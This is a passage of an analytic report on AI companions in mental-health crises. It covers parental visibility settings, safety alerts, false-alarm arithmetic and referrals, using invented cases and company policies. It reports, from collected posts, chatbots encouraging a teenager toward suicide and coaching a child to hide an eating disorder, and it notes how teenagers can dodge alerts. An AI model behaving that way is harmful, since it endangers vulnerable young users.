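A companion cannot reliably judge when illness has removed a person's capacity to decide. When it sees signs such as several nights without sleep, it should slow down and involve someone who can make that judgment. The companion should be firmer with a 15-year-old like Hannah. If she wants to stop taking an antidepressant, it should steer her toward talking to the prescriber and a safe parent.

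### Renata wants to stop her lithium

Renata, who is 34, wrote a short care plan with her psychiatrist while she was well. It lists two nights with less than four hours of sleep as an early sign of mania. Under the plan, the companion should not help with large financial commitments until 48 hours after she first has the idea, and should suggest calling the clinic or her sister Paula.

At 3:40 on a Wednesday morning, a user writes that she has slept three hours a night since Sunday and has never felt better. She has designed a chain of bakeries and wants help with a loan application. She also says she will stop taking her lithium tonight because it slows her thinking.

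Any one of these messages could come from a healthy person. A companion that handled them separately might praise the bakeries, start on the loan and list the side effects of lithium, and each reply would sound helpful. Together they match what Renata asked it to look out for. It could reply:

> I can help you write down the bakery idea in a few lines so it's still there on Friday. Your plan says to wait two days on anything like a loan. It also lists short sleep as an early sign, and you've had three nights of it. Stopping lithium is your decision, but stopping suddenly can bring on an episode quickly, so I won't help you do that. Have you been vomiting, very shaky, unsteady or confused? If not, could you call the clinic when it opens? Would you like to call Paula too?

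The reply begins with questions about physical symptoms because lithium poisoning could not wait until morning. It postpones the business without mocking it. It doesn't tell Renata that she is manic, because the companion can't establish that and she would probably dispute it.

Renata might answer that it is her body and that everyone wants her slow. The companion should agree that the choice is hers and not repeat its warning. Her complaint about slow thinking may be justified, and her psychiatrist may be able to help. The companion could offer to draft a message: "I've slept three hours a night since Sunday and want to stop lithium because it slows my thinking. Can someone call me today?" If she refuses to send it, the companion can ask whether she would speak to the clinic before skipping a dose.

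The companion should also bring the conversation to a close. When Renata is becoming ill, she writes to it until dawn, so a lively reply at four in the morning keeps her awake. It would help to give shorter answers, offer no new ideas about bakeries, and suggest that she leave her phone in another room. Advising her to raise the matter at her next appointment would usually be sensible, but the appointment may be weeks away, which is probably too late this time.

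## Choosing what parents can see

Users tell a companion that supports treatment things a parent might want to know, such as that they skipped a dose or had a run of bad nights. The company could show a parent none of this, some of it, or all of it. People who argue about parental oversight often have different amounts of access in mind, so it helps to separate five levels.

### Five levels of visibility

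| Level | What a parent learns | What the teenager loses | Ages it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings only | Which features are on and when the product is available | Some control, but no privacy about what they write | 16 and 17 |
| Time of use | How long and how late the teenager uses it | Privacy about habits, especially at night | 13 and over |
| Topic summary | Which subjects came up recently | The freedom to raise a subject without a parent noticing | 13 to 15, or older if the teenager agrees |
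| Summary of risky exchanges | What the system found worrying and roughly what happened | Privacy about the most sensitive conversations | Under 13, or older for a limited time after a serious incident |
| Full transcript | Everything the teenager and the companion wrote | All privacy in the conversation | Under 13, preferably read together, or older for a short time after a crisis |

The ages are a judgment based on how capacity grows, and no trial has established them.

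Suppose Hannah, who is 15 and depressed, has talked to her assistant past midnight on four nights this week about her therapy sessions. If her mother can see only the settings, she learns that memory is on. A record of when Hannah used the assistant would show the late nights, and her mother could ask about those without knowing what Hannah wrote. A topic summary might add "health" and "relationships". A summary of risky exchanges might be empty, because Hannah may never write anything that the system flags when she goes over a therapy session. The full transcript would show her mother what Hannah said about her in therapy, which the therapist had promised to keep private.

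Showing parents when their child uses the companion gives them useful information with little loss of privacy. Late-night use can reveal lost sleep, which matters whatever the cause, and a parent can act on it by moving the phone out of the bedroom. But a parent can't tell from usage times whether the child spent an hour on chemistry homework or in despair.

A summary of risky exchanges is broader than a safety alert, which concerns serious danger. It might also include flirting, swearing, drugs or bullying, so someone has to decide what counts as risky, and parents and professionals disagree about this.

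### What four companies show

OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI do not show parents a teenager's messages, but they differ in what they show instead. Meta shows a summary of topics, as *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* explains. Character.AI shows how much time the teenager spends on it, according to *character ai parental insights faq*, a copy of Character.AI's help page published by k-ID, which provides support for the parents' dashboard. Google has published guidance for parents of children under 13 who use its assistant, Gemini.

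| Company and account | What a parent can see | What a parent cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: linked account, ages 13 to 17 | Settings, and safety alerts in limited situations | Conversations, chat history or real-time activity |
| Meta: supervised teenager's account | Up to ten topics from the past seven days, and time spent on the app | The teenager's messages or the AI's replies |
| Character.AI: linked teenager's account | Daily time in the app, and a weekly digest | Messages or other content |
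| Google: supervised account, under 13 | Whether Gemini is on, and an email when the child first uses it | The guidance describes no view of conversations |

Character.AI used to show parents more. Its original weekly email, launched in March 2025, also listed the characters a teenager talked to most and the time spent with each, according to Axios' *Character.AI launches tool for "parental insights"* (2025). If a girl spends most evenings with a female character from a romance series, her parents may draw conclusions about her sexuality from that list without seeing any messages.

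It is not entirely clear whether Character.AI has removed this list. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, quotes a Character.AI safety page from May 2026 that still says parents can see the top characters. The safety page also says a parent must confirm a teenager's request to stop sharing, while the help page says the teenager can unlink the account and the parent is notified afterward. A teenager deciding whether to invite a parent needs to know which page is correct.

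Character.AI also records time from the day the account opens, so a parent who links to it in June can see the hours from January. The invitation screen should tell the teenager this. The hours now cover different activity, because users under 18 can no longer hold open-ended chats with characters. Teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with them, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner.

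What Google lets parents see and do depends on the child's age. Parents of children under 13 can see how long a child uses each app and can sign in to the child's account, and Google tells the children this. A parent who can sign in may not need a dashboard, but there may be little to read because Google doesn't offer these children its setting for keeping Gemini activity. If a teenager and parent add supervision to the teenager's existing account, the parent can block apps and manage how Google collects activity data.

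### How Meta's topic summaries work

According to *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, Meta launched its summaries in April 2026 in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and Brazil, and planned to extend them worldwide within weeks. A parent who supervises a teenager's account on an app can open a dashboard and see what topics the teenager asked Meta AI about in that app over the past seven days. The list has at most ten topics and no messages, and the teenager can see the same topics.

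Meta sorts questions under 16 headings, including School, Entertainment, Vehicles, Relationships, and Health and Well-being. In its examples, a question about an easy after-school snack counts as Lifestyle, and one about a friend whose siblings ignore him counts as Relationships. If a teenager's messages are too short or vague to sort, a parent may see no topics.

Each heading covers several sub-topics, and Meta shows the parent all of them, whichever one the teenager raised. If a boy asks about a sprained ankle, his mother sees a list that also includes emotional health and "substance use and recovery". Meta explains this on its help page, but a worried parent may not read it. The vagueness protects a boy who did ask about drugs, but it could also make a parent suspect one who didn't. Showing only the main heading would keep most of the protection and cause less suspicion.

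The list includes subjects that Meta AI refused to discuss. Meta has trained it not to discuss suicide or eating disorders with teenagers or have romantic or sexual conversations with them, and to point them to other help where appropriate. A teenager who asks about one of these subjects may get no real answer, but a parent may still see that they asked.

Meta also gives parents eleven questions, written with the Cyberbullying Research Center, for starting a conversation. In one, the parent mentions a topic from the list and asks what has been on the teenager's mind. The guidance suggests looking at the list together instead of checking it alone, and warns against reacting with alarm. This is good advice, because a parent learns very little from a heading like Relationships until the teenager explains it. But a parent can ignore the advice and secretly check the dashboard every night, and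 it will work just as well.

### What a topic label can give away

Even a broad heading can expose a secret, because parents combine it with what they already know. A 15-year-old boy's topic list might usually show School, Entertainment and Vehicles. One week he asks whether a crush on a teammate means he is gay, and Relationships appears for the first time. His father taps it and finds "couples" and "self-identity". If his father has already been wondering about him, the new heading gives him a reason to ask, and the boy must lie or come out before he is ready. With a narrower label, such as "sexual orientation", his father would find out without asking.

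Teenagers use companions for this. Berkane and colleagues collected teenagers' posts, including one from someone who had started questioning their orientation after a sexual role-play with a female character. Another post described using AI advice to make sense of a relationship and realizing that what had seemed like bullying was sexual assault.

A label about abuse can be even more dangerous, because the parent who reads it may be the abuser. Suppose Joel's father is violent when he drinks, and on Sunday night Joel tells his AI companion about a bad weekend. On Monday his father sees the label "Relationships", with "families" and "relationship struggles" beneath it. He can guess what Joel wrote about without the transcript, and he may want to know who else Joel has told.

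A company that uses topic summaries could reduce these risks in several ways:

- Leave sexuality, gender identity, pregnancy and abuse off the list entirely, and tell both parent and teenager in advance that the list omits some subjects.
- Avoid any sign that it has left something out, since "one topic hidden" would invite the question.
- Show the teenager the list a day before the parent, with a private way to report that sharing it would be unsafe.
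- Update the list on a fixed day each week, so that a parent cannot match a new topic to last night's argument.

Leaving these subjects out of the list means that a loving mother wouldn't learn from it that her daughter had been assaulted. The companion would have to help the daughter tell her mother or find another adult to tell. That is slower than showing the mother a label, but the daughter can choose someone safe.

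### What parents and professionals ask for

Most research on what parents want to see relies on interviews about sample conversations. The 24 parents in Driscoll and colleagues' study wanted chatbots to ask before advising. The researchers also asked them what they would want to know about each simulated exchange and how they would want to be told. They chose exchanges that four other parents had found realistic but disagreed about, such as one in which a child asks how to open a door without a key.

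Twenty of the 24 parents wanted an alert about worrying activity, 13 wanted full transcripts and 8 wanted summaries. Parents could ask for more than one of these, and many saw transcripts and summaries as additions to alerts. What they wanted depended more on their child's age and personality than on the exchange they were looking at. Parents of older children asked for transcripts less often.

The study is better evidence of which options parents consider than of how many parents want each one. Only half of the parents had a child of 13 or over, and reading one troubling exchange after another may have made them want to see more. The researchers didn't interview any children. They recommended privacy as the default, with parents stating a purpose and a time limit for any further access. This fits the test for surveillance well, because it limits what parents do with the information and sets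 an end date for the access.

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used eight excerpts from real conversations with Character.AI characters. The researchers selected them from 253 conversations donated by 11 people aged 13 to 21. They held five interviews to test the method and 21 for the main study, with 8 parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology, whom the researchers call experts. They assigned four excerpts to each participant in the main study, but four of the experts completed only part of it.

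Parents often called a whole conversation high risk because of a single mention of suicide or one flirtatious exchange, while experts looked for patterns over time, such as repeated references to self-harm or growing dependence. Many parents wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as emergencies, and one wanted to know about "even the most minor conversation", in the researchers' paraphrase. Experts mostly wanted to involve parents only in a crisis. One argued that no teenager would willingly use a product that logged every conversation for parents.

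A summary based on single events would be long, and most entries would describe ordinary teenage behavior. A parent might stop reading it, or punish a child for something that never happened again. A summary based on patterns would be shorter and probably more useful, but the company would have to analyze weeks of private conversation to produce it. The summary would also miss a danger that a teenager mentioned only once.

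The parents and experts agreed on more than this contrast suggests. Both groups thought a notified parent should get context and advice on how to respond instead of a raw transcript. They disagreed mostly about how serious something must be before a parent is told. The samples were small, and Yu and colleagues counted anyone who was both a parent and a professional as an expert, so some of the experts were also speaking as parents.

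The interviews also help explain why sensitive labels are dangerous. Some parents worried that companions would promote values that conflicted with their family's beliefs about sexual identity. One expert warned that a companion could put a young person at risk by directly contradicting their parents on gender or sexuality. Some of the parents who most want to see a label about these topics might react badly to it.

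### How parents find things out

Designers can't learn what parents would notice by asking them what they want to see. Berkane and colleagues' comparison of Reddit posts offers some evidence about what parents notice. Teenagers' posts mentioned emotional support as a benefit more than five times as often as parents' posts did, and loneliness, a common theme among teenagers, was largely absent from parents' posts.

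The exact size of the gap is uncertain. An AI model classified the posts, and it agreed only moderately with human coders on this category (a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). Many parents were also writing about young children, who use chatbots differently. Still, classification errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

More access would not necessarily close the gap. Parents in these posts supervised mostly by reading chat logs, where emotional support is easy to miss, and one parent knew that her daughter was deleting chats. A topic summary might work slightly better than a transcript, since a heading such as "emotional health" would be easier to notice than the same subject spread across a hundred ordinary messages. Parents would still have to ask their child what the conversations meant.

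In *Parental Monitoring*, Stattin and Kerr (2000) pointed out that studies of monitoring had usually measured how much parents knew about their children's lives, but not how they found out. They surveyed 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents, and separated what children volunteered from what parents learned by asking questions or setting rules. Parents' knowledge came mainly from what children chose to tell them. Children who told their parents more also got into less trouble, and this link was stronger than the link between trouble and parents' questions or rules.

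A single survey can't show which came first, since a boy who steals has good reason to tell his parents less. Later studies followed families over time or looked at different groups:

- Kerr, Stattin and Burk (2010) followed 938 Swedish seventh and eighth graders for two years. What teenagers disclosed predicted what their parents later knew, but parents' questions and rules did not.
- Fletcher, Steinberg and Williams-Wheeler (2004) found more support for parental control in American data. Parents who exercised more control knew more, and their children had fewer problems.
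- Laird, Marrero and Sentse (2010) found that parents' questions seemed to help more when teenagers spent a lot of time unsupervised.
- Hawk and colleagues (2013) followed 497 Dutch adolescents and their parents. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents knew less a year later. For mothers, greater secrecy by the adolescent helped explain the drop.

The original claim has held up fairly well, but it doesn't mean parents should stop asking. A teenager is more likely to tell a parent who shows interest, and rules seem to help in some families. These studies also predate AI companions, and they mostly measured control by things like whether teenagers needed permission to go out, which is different from reading their private messages. The Dutch study comes closest to a parent reading transcripts, and its result is discouraging.

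Children often dislike monitoring software. *Safety vs. Surveillance* (Ghosh et al., 2018) analyzed 736 reviews of parental-control apps by children aged 8 to 19. In 76% of them, the child gave the app one star, and many complained that it had damaged their relationship with their parents. Angry children are more likely to write reviews, and an app can annoy a child and still keep the child safe, but teenagers will also try to get around a product they hate.

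### Broad or narrow access

Parents have serious reasons for wanting transcripts. They have information about their child that no classifier has, so a sentence that looks harmless to the company might alarm a mother who remembers what her child went through last winter. Some parents have discovered danger by reading their child's chats. In the posts that Berkane and colleagues collected, one parent found a chatbot encouraging her daughter toward suicide, and others described a chatbot giving a child ways to hide an eating disorder. A parent who waits for a child to speak may wait too long, especially since some teenagers write that they confide only in ChatGPT. And a parent who is legally responsible for a 13-year-old can reasonably refuse to rely on a company's judgment about what is serious.

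The argument for narrow access also starts from the fact that some teenagers confide only in a companion. If they learn that their parents can read everything, they may stop confiding, delete the chats or move to a product with fewer safeguards. The parents would then have a complete record of harmless conversations and know less than before. Narrow access also limits the harm from parents like Joel's father, whom the company can't reliably identify.

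For most teenagers, narrow access seems the better default if alerts work reasonably well. Parents' demand for transcripts falls as children get older, and research on monitoring suggests that parents can learn less when teenagers feel watched. A company could show parents of 13- to 15-year-olds the time of use and, if it takes the precautions above, a short list of broad topics. For 16- and 17-year-olds, it could show settings and time of use, with topics added only if the teenager agrees. After a suicide attempt, a family might agree with a clinician on fuller access for a few weeks, with the end date visible to everyone.

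Some of the evidence against broad access is weaker than opponents of such access assume. The expert who said teenagers wouldn't use a monitored product was making a prediction, and the trial of doctors' confidentiality promises found only modest differences in what students said they would disclose. A company could test the prediction by randomly offering some newly linked families a topic summary and others only the time of use. It could compare how many teenagers unlink, how late they use the product, and how often they say they have told a parent about a problem. It would also need to ask whether they had opened another account, because a drop in worrying conversations could mean they had moved elsewhere.

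Other disagreements are easier to settle. Researchers could show parents a sample topic list and ask what they think the child wrote, which would reveal how often a label like "substance use and recovery" misleads them. Clinicians could read transcripts that families had agreed to share and count the dangers that a parent would have caught but an alert missed. It would be much harder to establish whether showing parents transcripts prevents suicide, because suicide is so rare that a trial would need a very large number of families.

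Parents and professionals might accept all these results and still disagree about what parents should see. If reading a 16-year-old's chats made her slightly safer and did no measurable harm, some parents would think that justified reading them, while others would think she was still owed privacy. They would disagree even more about whether a father is entitled to know that his son is questioning his sexuality when nobody is in danger.

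## Alerting a parent or trusted contact

Parents can learn of an emergency through a safety alert without seeing their child's messages, but this requires the company's software to scan the child's conversations and its staff to read some of them. Whether the alerts make a teenager safer depends on how often the software and staff are right, and on who receives the alert.

### From a message to an alert

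Suppose Hannah, who is 15 and has linked her account to her mother's, writes at 11:40 one night that she has been saving up her antidepressants. A well-designed alert would go through five steps:

1. Software scores the conversation for signs of danger and flags it if the score passes a threshold.
2. A trained person reads the flagged conversation and judges how serious the danger is. This is human review.
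3. The company tells Hannah that it may contact her mother.
4. Her mother receives a short message.
5. The company checks that someone has seen the message and responded.

Software may mistake a song lyric for a confession or miss a plan written in slang. A human reviewer is more likely to recognize the lyric, but has never met Hannah and has only her words to judge by.

Reviewers need a rule for single remarks, but professionals disagree about what it should be. One of the experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed would report any mention of suicide, as in a counseling session. Another would respond to a passing mention with a hotline and involve parents only if it became a pattern. A third pointed out that clinicians distinguish vague negative feelings from specific plans. Based on that distinction, a workable rule might be to send an alert at the first mention of a plan or a method within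 reach, as in Hannah's message, but to wait for a pattern when a teenager only sounds hopeless.

Telling Hannah first gives her a chance to go to her mother herself or explain that she was writing a story. She might also close the app or act sooner. The company should therefore tell her but not wait for her reply. Her mother could then receive this:

> At 11:40 tonight, Hannah wrote something that suggests she may be thinking about suicide. A trained person read it and was concerned. We could be wrong, but please go to her now. Ask her directly if she is thinking about suicide, stay with her, and lock up any medicines. She knows we've contacted you. If she is hurt or has taken anything, call 911. You can call or text 988 for advice at any hour.

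The advice about medicines would appear in every suicide alert, so it wouldn't reveal that Hannah had mentioned pills. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide, though many parents worry that asking will plant the idea. Some participants in the study by Yu and colleagues also suggested adding a risk level or a color code.

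If Hannah's mother doesn't open the message within a few minutes, someone should phone her. The next day, the company should ask Hannah and her mother whether the alert was right, because otherwise it can't learn how often its reviewers make mistakes.

### What OpenAI and Meta send

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced the company's first alerts to parents, which covered possible self-harm. OpenAI expected some false alarms but thought it better to alert a parent than to stay silent. It added alerts about banned accounts in July 2026 and announced others about eating disorders in August.

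OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults name one trusted contact, such as a friend or relative. In July, Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* announced alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta planned to offer them worldwide by the end of 2026.

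| | OpenAI: linked teenager | OpenAI: Trusted Contact | Meta: supervised teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the recipient | Parent or teenager invites the other | The adult user; the contact must accept within a week | The supervising parent receives alerts |
| What can trigger an alert | Serious self-harm concerns, eating disorders, or a ban over violence | Serious self-harm concerns | Possible suicide or self-harm, even if intent is ambiguous |
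| Human review | Yes | Yes, before every alert | Yes, while Meta improves its detection |
| Warning to the user | None described | Yes, before review | None described |
| What the recipient gets | Type of concern and sources of support | General reason, a request to check in, and guidance | Notice of possible risk and expert guidance |

Of the three, Trusted Contact most clearly passes the test for surveillance. ChatGPT warns the user before reviewers look at the conversation and suggests ways to start talking to the contact. OpenAI aims to review these cases in under an hour and does not include a transcript in the alert.

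The feature doesn't fully cover Renata, who has bipolar disorder and relies on her sister Paula. If Renata stays up for three nights planning a chain of bakeries but says nothing about self-harm, Paula probably won't get an alert. If Renata does mention suicide while manic, she can remove Paula as a contact as soon as the warning appears. A company could give users the option, while they are well, to set a two-day delay on removing a contact. Users could also choose other signs that would trigger an alert, such as several nights without sleep.

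The descriptions of the teenage alerts don't mention a similar warning to the user. Adam's Law will require OpenAI and Meta to add one in California by July 2027.

Meta sends an alert when a teenager's intent is unclear, and accepts that it will sometimes worry parents without cause. This policy may suit a parent like Hannah's mother, but Meta does not explain in its announcement how reviewers should handle cases where a parent may be dangerous.

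### A test of ChatGPT's alerts

According to Tech Times UK, OpenAI has committed to alerting parents in under an hour once accounts are linked. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a test in which newly linked accounts produced no alerts. Testers played four invented teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who cut herself, one who restricted food and one who purged. They disclosed the danger explicitly from the start and talked for between under five minutes and an hour.

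Testers received four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, two arrived on one account, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, two arrived on another account, both within an hour. Neither post-launch alert gave the time of the conversation, so a parent who opened one on Saturday could not tell whether the danger was from that morning or the night before. ChatGPT sent no more alerts when the testers kept writing about suicide and eating disorders.

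The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That would be a bad design, because a teenager who had used ChatGPT for homework all year could disclose a suicide plan without triggering an alert. But there are other possible explanations, since the accounts that produced alerts were paid and the new ones were free, and some of the new ones may not have been linked for long enough. The tests show that alerts can fail after an explicit disclosure, but they don't show why.

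Press reports of two alerts across 450 prompts make the result sound worse than it was. Psychiatrists had judged that 251 of those prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number, but the threshold for that is lower than for alerting a parent. All 450 prompts came from one account, and a parent needs one timely alert and perhaps a reminder, not 251 messages. OpenAI disputes the tests, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). It could answer most of these questions by publishing how many alerts it sends, how quickly they arrive and how many parents later say they were right.

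The institute also found that mental health apps made for teenagers did better. When testers told these apps about similar dangers, someone phoned a parent within 15 minutes. The apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which makes it easier to phone every family.

One of the invented teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father. Testers had her write, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now". The institute counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting her father could have been a worse failure. A good test would check whether the company found another adult to alert.

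### One week with a million linked accounts

Even an accurate detector raises many false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 linked teenage accounts, and 0.15% of the teenagers, or 1,500, are at serious risk in a given week. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of its weekly users who have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, as reported in ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). That figure covers users of all ages, and people can be in danger without writing about it. The other rates in this example are invented.

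The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, which means it flags 90% of the teenagers who are at risk. It has a specificity of 99.5%, which means it correctly ignores 99.5% of those who are not. Each week it flags:

- 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 teenagers at risk
- 998,500 × 0.005 ≈ 4,993 teenagers not at risk

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged teenagers who are at risk. Here it is 1,350 ÷ 6,343, or 21%. Nearly four in five flags are false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one in 200 of the teenagers who are safe.

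Reviewers then read all 6,343 cases. If they pass 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones, the company sends 1,215 correct alerts and about 499 false ones, so 71% of its alerts are correct. But it sends no alert for 285 teenagers at risk, because the detector misses 150 and reviewers reject another 135.

At five minutes a case, review takes about 529 hours a week, or just over three reviewers on duty at all times. The company would need more reviewers at busy times to send every alert within an hour.

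A company that wants to miss fewer teenagers can lower the detector's threshold or tell reviewers to send more of the doubtful cases:

| Version | Cases to review | Hours of review | Alerts sent | Correct alerts | At risk but missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6,343 | 529 | 1,714 | 71% | 285 |
| Lower detector threshold: 97% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 21,425 | 1,785 | 3,307 | 40% | 190 |
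| More lenient reviewers: pass 98% of true cases, 40% of false | 6,343 | 529 | 3,320 | 40% | 177 |
| Original detector and reviewers, but only 0.05% at risk | 5,448 | 454 | 905 | 45% | 95 |

The lower threshold reaches 95 more teenagers at risk each week, but it also sends about 1,500 more false alerts, or about 16 for each additional teenager reached. If every false alert went to a different family, about one in ten linked families would receive one within a year, compared with about one in 40 in the original example.

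Meta's policy treats ambiguous cases much as the lenient reviewers do. With these numbers, lenient review reaches slightly more teenagers than the lower threshold does and requires less than a third of the reading. But reviewers can't help the 150 teenagers the detector never flags, so a company still has to check a sample of unflagged conversations for missed cases.

The last row matters because nobody outside these companies knows the true rate of danger among linked teenagers. If danger is a third as common as assumed, more than half of the alerts are false, even though the detector and reviewers are just as accurate.

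### What happened in schools

American schools have used similar systems for years. Software such as Gaggle scans what students write on school accounts, and Gaggle's staff check flagged material before alerting the school.

The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, and reported in 2025 that Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 that came from homework. Gaggle also looks for drugs, violence and sexual content, so the figure does not measure its accuracy on suicide alone. Still, it is a reason not to assume that human review will make 71% of alerts correct.

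Some mistakes had serious consequences. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl after software flagged an offensive joke she had made about killing people. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations. The count doesn't show how many of these may have saved a child's life and how many may have traumatized a child who was never in danger.

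A 2023 RAND report by Ayer and colleagues found that school staff credited monitoring with identifying students they would otherwise have missed. It also found very little research on whether monitoring prevents suicide. Schools have counselors who can look into an alert before anyone calls home, but a parent who receives one at midnight may have to work out what it means alone.

Monitoring can also expose secrets unrelated to danger. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, 29% of LGBTQ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. In the group's survey a year earlier, nearly six in ten students whose schools used monitoring said it kept them from sharing their true thoughts online.

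### Weighing the mistakes

Failing to send an alert when a teenager is suicidal can be fatal, while most false alarms cause a frightening night and perhaps a lasting quarrel. A company should therefore accept several false alarms to reach one more teenager in danger. The acceptable number depends on how much a correct alert helps and how much harm a false one does.

Call the benefit of a correct alert *B*, the harm of a false one *C*, and the probability that the danger is real *p*. An alert does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as:

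*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

If the benefit of a correct alert (*B*) is 20 times the harm of a false one (*C*), the company should send an alert whenever the chance of real danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Nobody can measure *B* and *C* precisely, but a company that writes down its estimates has to defend its threshold. *B* is smaller than the value of a life, because a parent who receives an alert can't always prevent a death. *C* grows if parents confiscate phones, or if they receive so many false alerts that they ignore a real one.

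Even a correct alert may do more harm than good if the parent is abusive, for example if Joel's father would beat him for confiding in an AI. *B* is then negative, and a more accurate detector doesn't help, so the company has to find a different recipient.

False alarms can also make alerts less effective by discouraging teenagers from confiding. In the worked example, the lower threshold sends 95 more correct alerts than the original one. That gain disappears if about 7% of the teenagers at risk stop confiding because they or their friends have been through a false alarm. Some experts Yu and colleagues interviewed feared this loss of trust, but the size of the effect in AI companions is unknown. Consumer Reports points out that teenagers can also avoid alerts by using ChatGPT without logging in.

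For suicide risk, a fairly strict detector with lenient reviewers seems the best starting point, as long as reviewers also check whether the parent is safe to alert. A company can be slower to alert parents about disordered eating, because there is usually time to look for a pattern and encourage the teenager to tell someone first. It should not wait if a teenager describes fainting or heart palpitations, as one of the institute's fictional teenagers did.

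Alerts should never be the only protection. They do nothing for teenagers without a linked account, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* argues from experience with social media that most families don't understand or adopt parental controls.

### Violence and emergency services

Companies are in a different position when a user threatens someone else, because the person in danger has no say in the arrangement. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Canada. The company banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the user, then 18, allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

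OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning", which was then the threshold for contacting the police. OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and no longer required a user to mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have reported the account. It also found that the attacker had used a second account, so a ban did not keep her off ChatGPT.

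The base-rate problem is worse for mass violence than for suicide because attackers are much rarer, so almost everyone the software flags will be angry, joking or writing fiction. This is a reason for caution about a looser threshold, even if one looks obviously right after a massacre. In the letter, O'Leary doesn't estimate how many other people OpenAI would report under the new rules.

Parents can be a better first contact than the police when a teenager's threats are vague. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) explains that when the company deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats or acts, it now alerts a linked parent and includes the reason for the ban. This could give a parent time to lock up a gun. It could also be disastrous for a teenager who wrote, after his father beat him, that he wanted to kill his father. He would lose the companion he confides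 in, and his father would learn that he had made violent threats. Before a company alerts a parent about violence, reviewers should check whether the teenager is threatening that parent and whether the parent was violent first.

Emergency services are the last resort when someone may die within hours. In September 2025, OpenAI was working out when to contact them, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent. Meta is building a way to contact them about adults and teenagers who use Meta AI. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals in a year. A company can therefore make such referrals on a large scale, but the number doesn't show how many of the people were in danger or what happened when help arrived.

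A company often can't send help unless the user shares their location, so the companion should ask for an address while the user is still replying. A police visit can frighten or endanger someone in crisis, particularly an adult like Renata who may be agitated and barely sleeping. Reviewers should ask for an ambulance or a mental health team where one is available, and pass on only what responders need to know.

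### Finding another adult for Joel

Suppose Joel's father has made him link their accounts, and Joel has never reported that his father is unsafe. At 1 a.m. on a Sunday, Joel writes that he has taken his father's sleeping pills out of the cabinet and plans to swallow them. He adds that his father will kill him if he finds out.

The reviewer should notice Joel's last sentence and hold the alert that the company would send to the linked parent under a simple rule. Joel may be exaggerating, since many teenagers write that a parent will kill them over a bad grade. But the reviewer can act without knowing whether he is, because Adam's Law allows a company to connect a child directly to a crisis service without telling a parent.

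Joel might prefer to choose someone in advance. OpenAI's Trusted Contact would suit him, but it excludes anyone under 18. A version for teenagers could let Joel name his aunt, who would have to accept and agree not to pass alerts on to his father. The company should check who she is, because an adult grooming a teenager could ask to be named. It could ask Joel how he knows her, refuse adults named by several unrelated teenagers, and keep the details of his messages out of the alert.

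Other adults have different limits:

- A school counselor knows how to respond and can find local help, but must report suspected abuse and probably won't see an alert before Monday.
- A therapist or doctor may know Joel's history, but few can answer a message in the middle of the night.
- A crisis counselor is available at any hour and doesn't need to involve his father, but can't take the pills away.
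- An emergency crew can reach him physically, but his father will almost certainly find out.

At one in the morning, the crisis counselor should be contacted first, while the companion keeps talking to Joel and asks him to move away from the pills. If he has named his aunt as a trusted contact, the company can phone her at the same time. If he has already taken the pills, or stops replying after saying he will, the company should call an ambulance even though his father will learn of it. The reviewer should tell the dispatcher that Joel may not be safe with his father, so that someone can speak to Joel alone.

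If Joel survives the night, he will still be in danger at home. The company should stop sending alerts to his father, without telling his father about the change, and record the decision as an account setting so that it doesn't depend on the companion's memory. A trained person should then contact Joel, through a channel his father can't read, to ask which adult should receive the next alert.

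## Referring users to human help and responding to refusal

In a referral, the companion recommends a person or service outside the conversation. The user decides who hears about the danger, whereas with an alert the company decides. Many people in a crisis refuse a referral. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop with AI companies, lists users who would rather talk to AI than to a human helper among the industry's main challenges.

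### Three ways to refer someone

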